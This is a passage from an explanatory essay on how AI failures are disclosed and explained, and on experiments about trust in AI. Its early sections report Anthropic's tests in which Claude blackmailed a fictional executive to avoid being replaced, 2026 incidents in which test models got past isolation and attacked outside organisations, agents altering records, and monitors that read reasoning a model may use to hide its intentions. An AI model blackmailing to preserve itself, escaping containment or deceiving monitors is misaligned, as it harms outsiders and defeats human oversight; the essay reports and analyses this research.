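Running one prompt 100 times gives a fairly precise rate for that prompt but does not measure how often a real email assistant would face such a choice, so the percentages are easy to misread. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave. It acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the news of the replacement might have encouraged the models to use the affair to prevent it. The company had seen no such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common.

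To test whether the models misbehaved only because they recognised the scenario as a test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The main results may therefore understate the problem. But a model's statements about its situation may not match the computation behind its actions, as the addition example showed, and Anthropic did not treat this result as conclusive.

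### What the press made of it

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* said the blackmail detail in the May report "attracted a lot of media attention" and called it one of the most entertaining parts of the document. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) told developers that the full study should be a "wake-up call". It made clear that the companies were simulated, but said that leading models "will choose to perform harmful actions" under enough pressure, whereas Anthropic had written that they did so "in at least some cases". When the threat was the only pressure, four of the 16 models never resorted to blackmail.

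These readers were reacting to the behaviour, since nobody yet knew what in training had caused it. Anthropic had also drawn attention to the behaviour by opening its account with the blackmail. Readers had to go much further into the study to learn that the models behaved well when nothing threatened them.

Anthropic's study extended the concern to other companies, as the attorneys general did when they applied OpenAI's admission about flattery to its competitors. Anthropic had better grounds because it had tested its competitors' models. The comparison was still not quite even, because Anthropic had tuned the scenarios on Claude and had not looked for others that might have made its competitors' models misbehave.

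### A cause, eleven months later

Anthropic published an explanation in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, write that it was "not initially clear" what had caused the failures. They considered three possibilities:

- Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded the wrong thing.
- Claude had picked up the behaviour from the rest of its training.
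- The safety training had gaps, so Claude fell back on patterns from the huge body of text it had first learned from.

Anthropic's researchers now think that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so it did not cover situations where Claude was an agent with an email account and faced a threat to its existence. On this account, Claude continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and many of the stories it had learned from were science fiction about dangerous AI.

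Two results support this. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the character of Claude. The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

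Better training material might reduce blackmail whatever the cause, so the fact that it worked does not prove the explanation was right. The same is true of the image networks retrained on stylised pictures.

The explanation helped the researchers choose between remedies. They first trained Claude on thousands of examples of proper behaviour in scenarios like the test's, but misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included Claude's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A quite different set of examples, in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma and Claude answers thoughtfully, produced the same improvement as the most successful test-like set with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

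Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer that relied on such training would make the fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Claude models, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5, had stopped blackmailing in tests and had achieved perfect scores. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, despite a blackmail rate near zero, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. For these two models, the perfect score is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a reader who took it as proof that the problem was fixed would be falsely reassured. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic still regarded the problem as unsolved.

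In 2026, Anthropic published further tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces. Some agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. By then, the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios.

### Models that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, the models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full risk. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems.

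Anthropic reported that summer that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The cause was partly different from that of OpenAI's incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that Anthropic's models had not technically escaped, because they had internet access by mistake. OpenAI needed stronger barriers, while Anthropic needed to check that its tests were set up as intended. Neither weak barriers nor mistaken access fully explains why the models then attacked outsiders.

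The distinction between the two causes did not last in the news. In December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents at both companies "broke out of testing environments", attributing the behaviour at both to the more alarming cause.

Early reactions also concerned the behaviour. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that researchers across the industry were worried and that "this is sci-fi stuff". Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, linked OpenAI's disclosure to the Trump administration's removal of AI rules and to a bill to pause state AI laws. Neither reaction depended on knowing how the models had got out.

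OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike and published its full report on August 26, several weeks after the first disclosure. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. Outsiders therefore had evidence from sources other than OpenAI. The lack of such evidence had been a weakness of the company's two accounts of the flattering update.

### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

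OpenAI changed its practices before that report appeared. On August 18, it announced that it had paused part of its newest model's training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models.

OpenAI also introduced automatic monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm that it was a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they would have to stop the training or test.

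Fortune pointed out a weakness similar to the one in the addition example. Research by Anthropic and others had shown that the reasoning a model writes out does not always reflect its real goals, so a monitor that reads this reasoning could miss misbehaviour. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The research explained one kind of failure and gave readers a specific reason to question a safeguard against another.

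On September 16, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had published six more cases and was starting a process for staff to report such cases. A rise in published cases may mean that the models misbehaved more often or that the company looked harder for misbehaviour.

Four days later, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI appears to have taken longer to stop the job than the August procedure allowed, unless staff at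 first judged the alert to be harmless.

OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing this kind of training. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an aspiration. On October 23, it announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, Reuters reported.

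OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's whole approach. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It repeatedly uses its strongest models to try to break the isolation so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would shorten only the last part of a delay like September's, because people still have to decide to give the order.

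These changes address inadequate isolation, the known cause of the escapes, but do less to address why the models attacked anyone. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI acknowledges in its document that developers cannot yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm at the research stage. The company has so far responded mainly by containing the behaviour.

OpenAI also set out when it would disclose incidents. Any employee can propose one for publication, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. The company says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm, and discloses them when possible and appropriate. This policy is more open than Cruise's was in 2023, but OpenAI still decides what is appropriate.

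### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to be transparent and to reduce the risks of their models. In October 2026, it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to people quoted in a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises.

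Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The investigations would concern incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves, which might make other developers less willing to disclose theirs.

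The Commission has reportedly asked what happened and who was affected, but the causes could matter more if it opens a case. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents occurred during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such failures. If it does, an investigator would have reason to ask what each company had known beforehand about its models and its test environment. The answers could differ between a company whose controls failed and one that left a connection open by mistake.

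### Surveys of trust in AI and its makers

Polling from 2025 shows no obvious effect of the early disclosures on public opinion. From June 9 to 15, 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% in August 2024. Between the two surveys, Anthropic published the addition finding and the first report of blackmail. Its full blackmail study came out a few days after the second survey ended.

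A survey by Gallup and Bentley University measured trust more directly than questions about concern do. In May 2025, it asked Americans how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 31% answered "some" or "a lot", up from 21% in 2023. But "businesses" includes banks that use chatbots as well as the companies that build them, and the question named no developer. Neither survey covers the attacks of 2026.

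Even a large reaction to one disclosure might not show up in national surveys of trust. In a hypothetical example, if one American in ten heard about the blackmail test and trust among them fell by 10 percentage points, the national figure would fall by one point. Two surveys of 5,000 people can easily differ by that much by chance. Over the same months, people also hear about new products, job losses and lawsuits, and many start using AI at work. Any of these could move the figure in either direction.

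As with Cruise and Waymo, a better survey would name the companies and be given to people before and after a disclosure. It would also need to record who had heard of the disclosure and what they thought had happened. Someone who believes Claude blackmailed a real executive and someone who knows the company was fictional may both report less trust, but for different reasons, which Anthropic would need to address separately.

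## Experiments on what people do when told why an AI fails

National polls reveal little about how people react to the cause of an AI failure. Researchers can test this more directly in experiments.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. The other two labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

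The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and which features they thought it used. They then saw explanations made with LIME, a method that the researchers introduced in the same paper. LIME explains one answer in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture with different patches hidden.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
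4. Fit a simple formula that gives each patch a share of the score.

The explanation consisted of the highest-scoring patches, which showed snow. Before seeing this explanation, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might use. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This experiment is direct evidence that revealing a shortcut can reduce misplaced trust. But it had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without an explanation, and the students knew more about machine learning than most users do. The classifier was also bad, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Someone who distrusted all AI would have given the right answer without learning anything from the explanation.

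Another of the team's experiments partly avoids this problem because people had to choose between two classifiers that sorted online messages about Christianity and atheism. One scored 94% on its test but relied on irrelevant words, including some from the messages' headers. The other, trained on data from which the researchers had removed such words, scored only 88.6% but worked better on new text. With LIME's explanations, people with no training in machine learning could pick the better one. Still, choosing the better of two systems is easier than deciding when to follow one of them.

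In *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides about this research, Singh first says the wolf classifier made "only 1 mistake" and then reveals that it detects snow. The explanation lowers trust because it exposes a fault that good results had hidden.

### When a reason for errors raises trust

For *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students at Cameron University in Oklahoma look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. They explained that the aid detected human-like forms, and that tree shadows sometimes have that shape.

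Students who heard this reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust wasn't warranted. The explanation made the aid's mistakes understandable but gave the students little help in spotting the next one, because they would have had to tell a soldier from a shadow themselves, which was the task the aid was meant to help with. The explanation of the wolf classifier's mistakes is easier to use because anyone can see whether a picture contains snow.

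People may trust a good system too little when they don't know why it makes errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which people could earn money by accurately forecasting outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some participants first saw an algorithm's forecasts, some saw a person's, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the algorithm or the person. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

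An explanation like Dzindolet's might have helped these participants, because the algorithm made the better forecasts. But Dzindolet's explanation raised trust in both good and bad aids.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues compared how trust in an AI is affected by explanations and by learning whether the AI had been right. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. After making a prediction, they saw the AI's and could revise their own. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that feedback on outcomes affected trust more than information about how the model reached its predictions, and that this information had no significant effect.

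The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance towards the AI's prediction that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Suppose someone first predicts a 25% chance of a second date and the AI predicts 50%. If the person changes their answer to 37.5%, the weight is 0.5. If they change it to 75%, they have gone well past the advice, and the weight is 2. The researchers treated this overshooting as irrational trust. They also found that some people distrusted the AI after a single failure.

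Feedback and explanations had only modest effects on how well people predicted. The explanations in these experiments were about a working model, so the results do not show how people would react to evidence of a fault.

### Distrust that spreads to other systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people, on whether distrust spreads from one AI system to another. Participants learned that an AI system or a human official had made an error in a public service, such as allocating benefits. They then judged a different AI system or a different official. The AI's failure lowered expectations of the other AI more than one official's failure lowered expectations of another. The researchers attribute this to participants' belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

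Distrust can also spread between tasks done by the same system. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people to judge an AI's labels for familiar and unfamiliar things. Half saw animals, from cats and dogs to the markhor, a wild goat, and half saw shapes, some of which the researchers had invented. When the AI started making mistakes on familiar items, such as calling an octopus a snake, people also relied on it less for unfamiliar items, which they could not check.

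Judging an AI's reliability on one kind of item by its performance on another is reasonable if it is about equally accurate on both. Pareek and colleagues warn that this leads to misplaced trust or distrust if the accuracies differ. A system might fail on cats because it learned a shortcut from its cat photographs and still be excellent at identifying markhors.

Longoni's results seem to conflict with the older experiments reviewed by Lee and See, in which a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent ones. This is possibly because the operators in those experiments could watch each controller work, whereas Longoni's participants knew little about the second system except that it was also AI. The California DMV was closer to the operators' position in 2023, when it had separate evidence about Cruise and Waymo and suspended only Cruise.

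Distrust that spreads from one AI system to others is sometimes justified. Kauffmann and colleagues showed with CLIP that products built on a foundation model can inherit its shortcut, so a fault in one product is a good reason to check the others. An explanation that identifies the shared model or training data could help a buyer decide which systems to doubt. Longoni's experiments compared failures by AI with failures by people, so they don't show whether naming the cause would have limited the spread of distrust.

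### Clinicians who received biased advice

The US FDA has called for medical AI to be transparent enough for clinicians to review its reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explaining a model's reasoning to clinicians protects them from a faulty model. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 states.

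The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI advice, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see a heat map with each piece of advice.

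Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how much it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard models did good. Heat maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, though even a 7.2-point improvement would have left much of the harm.

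The heat maps did hint at the problem by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In an example published by the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the patient did not have it and the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

One reason is that a heat map shows where a model found something but not what it found or why that mattered. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote Jabbour as saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Here, a clinician had to notice the coloured bone, recognise it as a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Even that conclusion might not have seemed alarming, since older patients do get pneumonia more often.

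AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had no reason to look for such a fault.

The bias was also hard to see in a single case. Someone would have had to compare patients over and under 80 to notice that the model nearly always predicted pneumonia for the older group. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting one prediction and trusting a whole model, and they designed a version of LIME that picks a representative set of examples to help people decide whether to trust the model. The students who studied the wolf classifier saw several explanations that pointed to snow and were asked what the classifier was using. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only three biased cases and had patients to diagnose.

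Nobody told the clinicians that the model overpredicted pneumonia in patients over 80, so the trial tested whether they could discover the fault from explanations of single outputs, not how they would respond if told about it. A warning about age might have worked better because clinicians can see a patient's age in the notes and would know when to doubt the model's advice.

Even specialists in explanation methods may miss a shortcut that they don't already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on shortcuts they had added to the pictures, then tested three kinds of explanation, including heat maps. None reliably revealed a shortcut to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially an inconspicuous one such as a blurred background. The heat maps also sometimes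 pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use, which could lead someone to reject a sound model.

Other trials with doctors suggest that explanations add little accuracy even when the AI is sound. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI advice raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further. In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, and the last increase was not significant.

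The neurosurgeons' results come from a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The best of these eight randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. People understood and trusted counterfactual explanations, which are pictures altered so that the AI's answer would change, more than LIME or a type of relevance map. The participants were not medical experts, so doctors might respond differently.

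*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that deliberately misleading explanations of a problematic model could persuade people with expertise in the subject to trust it. A seller could use such explanations, but might not need to hide anything, since clinicians in Jabbour's experiment failed to act on the relevant evidence even though the heat maps showed it.

### Explanations from language models

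A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

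The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text that the model produced before giving its answer
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
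|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong answers was as large as it was for people who saw both sides.

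The two-sided version had the lowest rate of accepting wrong answers, which matters most when such mistakes have serious consequences. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% comes to about seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument afterward, so it could not be a record of how the first model had worked. Like Claude's account of carrying the 1, it was plausible but could give people a false idea of what the model had done.

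When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so people who rejected them were usually right. Palod and colleagues warn against taking the higher accuracy as a sign that bad explanations improve judgement.

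### Apologies and repairs after an error

Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake, and the apology may give a cause. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a research citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. One kind just contained the words "I'm sorry", another gave a cause, and a third expressed sympathy. The same correction followed each kind of apology.

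Overall, people preferred an apology that explained the cause of the error. They also preferred one when the chatbot gave the wrong reservation time, where the explanation was that it had overlooked a time difference. They had no clear preference when the chatbot invented a citation, where the explanation was that it produced text from patterns in its training data without checking it. That cause applies to almost everything a chatbot writes, so it might reasonably make a user doubt its other answers.

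When the chatbot gave sexist career advice, people preferred a sympathetic apology to one that blamed stereotypes in the training data. Some thought the explanation justified the sexism or shifted the blame. Across all three situations, 12.4% of the reasons people gave for rejecting explanatory apologies were that they made excuses or blamed something else. Only 4.5% of the reasons for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned trustworthiness. The experiment measured which apology people liked, which may have little to do with whether they would follow the chatbot's next answer.

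Other experiments have tested whether an AI should accept blame for its errors or place it elsewhere. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants thought AI agents recovered better from errors when their apologies accepted blame than when they blamed others. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song gave 193 people investment advice from an AI that made errors. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, accepting blame restored more trust when the agent was human-like, while blaming outside circumstances worked better when it was machine-like. In both cases, the style of the apology changed people's opinion of the agent without giving them new information about its reliability.

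Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tried to separate the effect of admitting a fault from the effect of naming it. They had 54 people, mostly students and university staff, solve six shape puzzles with a robot arm. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or fail to pick one up. The robot then carried on without comment, played a recorded apology saying that something might have gone wrong, or played one that named the mistake. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed pickup, it also corrected the mistake.

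Participants' average trust rating fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any errors to 5.69 after the first error. When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, both kinds of apology led to higher trust than no reaction. But naming the mistake and correcting it did not raise trust significantly more than the vague apology did. None of the reactions made a significant difference when the robot had frozen, perhaps because it had already started moving again.

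This suggests that people may give credit for an admission whether or not it contains useful information. With so few participants, though, the researchers could have missed a real benefit from naming the fault. Their explanations were also shallow, since "I didn't fully close my gripper" does not explain why the gripper stayed open or when the fault will happen again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues in which specific explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements.

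Tabatabaei and colleagues also describe work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its first failure. A company that announces a repair before testing it properly may lose trust in the same way.

Pareek and colleagues compared four messages shown after an AI had gone through a period of errors: an apology, a denial, a promise to improve, and an announcement that the AI's model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. The AI then became equally accurate for everyone. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. The update announcement worked best, raising trust above its original level. The apology was second best, and the denial worked worst.

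The AI in this experiment was highly accurate at the start and again at the end, so people had no obvious reason to trust it more than before. The announcement included no explanation of what had gone wrong and no test results. If a company made the same announcement after an update that fixed nothing, it might falsely reassure its users.

### Explained court rulings

A court can also use an explanation to make a decision more acceptable. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 10, 2026) described an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

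On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly because people felt the court was treating them with respect.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one. The difference shrank when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret and when the person being judged had a hearing.

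Neither result shows that people became better at recognising a wrong decision. Fewer appeals are an improvement if the rulings are sound, but courts also discover mistakes through appeals. If a flawed AI had influenced a ruling, an explanation that discouraged an appeal would have left the error in place. To detect this, the Dublin researchers would have had to include some faulty rulings and check whether people were still willing to appeal them.

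### Why the results seem to conflict

The table sorts the main experiments by what the researchers explained and what they measured.

| Experiment | What was explained | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | A demonstrated shortcut | Stated trust | Fell for a bad model |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | A possible fault | Stated trust and reliance | Rose, even for a bad aid |
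| Tabatabaei and colleagues | A fault just seen | Stated trust | No significant gain over a vague apology |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Single outputs | Accuracy with AI advice | No significant protection from bias |
| Palod and colleagues | Single outputs | Answers accepted | More correct answers accepted, mixed effect on wrong ones |
| Ahn and colleagues | A model's predictions | Reliance | No significant effect |
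| The Dublin court experiment | The AI's process or one recommendation | Stated trust and intention to appeal | Trust rose, intention to appeal fell |

Sorting the experiments this way helps reconcile Ribeiro's results with Jabbour's. The students saw what the classifier was doing across a set of pictures, while the clinicians saw clues to individual predictions and had to work out the pattern themselves. Perhaps, then, explanations of single outputs seldom expose a fault, but people respond once someone has identified it.

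Trust fell in Ribeiro's experiment and rose in Dzindolet's partly also because the first explanation demonstrated a shortcut, while the second described only a possible fault. Students who learned about the snow could predict when the classifier would fail, but those who learned about the shadows had a reason to excuse errors and no easy way to predict them.

People's prior beliefs may matter just as much. The students in Dzindolet's study had lost trust after seeing errors, and the explanation made those errors seem less serious. The students in Ribeiro's study had seen mostly correct answers, and the explanation showed that some were correct for the wrong reason. The same information could therefore raise trust in people who have just seen a system fail and lower it in people who have seen it succeed. None of these experiments tested the same explanation on both groups, so this remains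 a hypothesis.

The choice of measure explains less of the difference between the studies' results. The dermatologists' stated trust rose without a gain in accuracy, but in Dzindolet's experiments trust and reliance rose together. The contrast with Ribeiro's study therefore isn't just a difference between what people said and what they did.

None of the experiments in the table includes the most important combination, which is telling people about a demonstrated shortcut and then counting how often they follow the system's right and wrong advice. Researchers could adapt Jabbour's design by adding a group of clinicians who read, before seeing any patients, that the model overpredicts pneumonia in people over 80. If the warning worked, these clinicians would reject more of the bad advice about older patients and still follow the good advice about younger ones, but if it caused a trust collapse,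 they would reject both.

Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose each group has 25 people, each person judges four wrong answers, and a warning cuts the share they accept from 50% to 40%. Chance alone could quite often produce that difference of 10 answers in 100. Ribeiro's 27 students, Tabatabaei's 54 puzzle solvers and Palod's groups of 25 are too few to measure effects of this size precisely. Jabbour's trial was much larger, but it still left nearly ten points of uncertainty about the benefit of heat maps.

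The tasks were also artificial. Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong because false trust would be rare with a nearly perfect system. With a system that is right 95% of the time, people would see few errors and might stop checking. The clinicians in Jabbour's study judged written cases, so their mistakes could not harm a patient. They also could not ask a colleague or order another test. The people in the court experiment had not really lost a case.

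Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether people remember the cause of a failure weeks later or keep only a general impression that the AI is unreliable. All of them studied individuals. A hospital committee that learns an AI relies on a shortcut can take advice, ask the vendor for separate results by age, and delay its purchase until it has those results. Committees also have to consider budgets, contracts and legal duties, unlike students judging pictures of wolves.

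## How to report a discovered failure

A hospital committee can ask a vendor for results by age only if it knows that age affects the model's answers. The committee usually depends on whoever found the fault to report it clearly. That researcher or company might hope to restore people's trust, which the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues is the wrong goal.

### Well-placed trust as the aim

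In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. Since other people decide whether to trust an organisation, it can't rebuild trust directly. It can only be trustworthy and offer usable evidence of its competence, honesty and reliability. O'Neill says people judge these qualities for particular tasks. She might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus.

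In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill explained why more information may not help. Doctors meet the rules by giving patients long consent forms that many can't understand. She thinks patients might trust a doctor more after a simple, honest account. But simplifying can also mislead, as when school league tables treat the same exam mark as equal across subjects. AI developers face both problems. A hospital buyer may learn little from a long technical report, and a single accuracy score can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. The dispute over whether anyone read model cards was partly about these problems.

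O'Neill also describes evidence that a non-expert can judge. She trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which makes it vulnerable to its customers. An AI company could make itself vulnerable in a similar way by letting outsiders test a repaired model and publish whatever they find.

Newspapers may predictably turn a report into a scare even if careful readers understand it. Evans, in *Speak No Evil*, argues that scientists should work to ensure that people interpret their findings correctly, because misrepresented research can hurt people, society gives scientists power as specialists, and scientists have an interest in protecting themselves. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, holds scientists responsible for the "readily foreseeable uses" of their work. Misreading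 a finding is not quite the same as using it, but a hospital may act on its misreading. It therefore seems fair to expect researchers to prevent the misunderstandings they can foresee, though not every claim a headline writer makes up.

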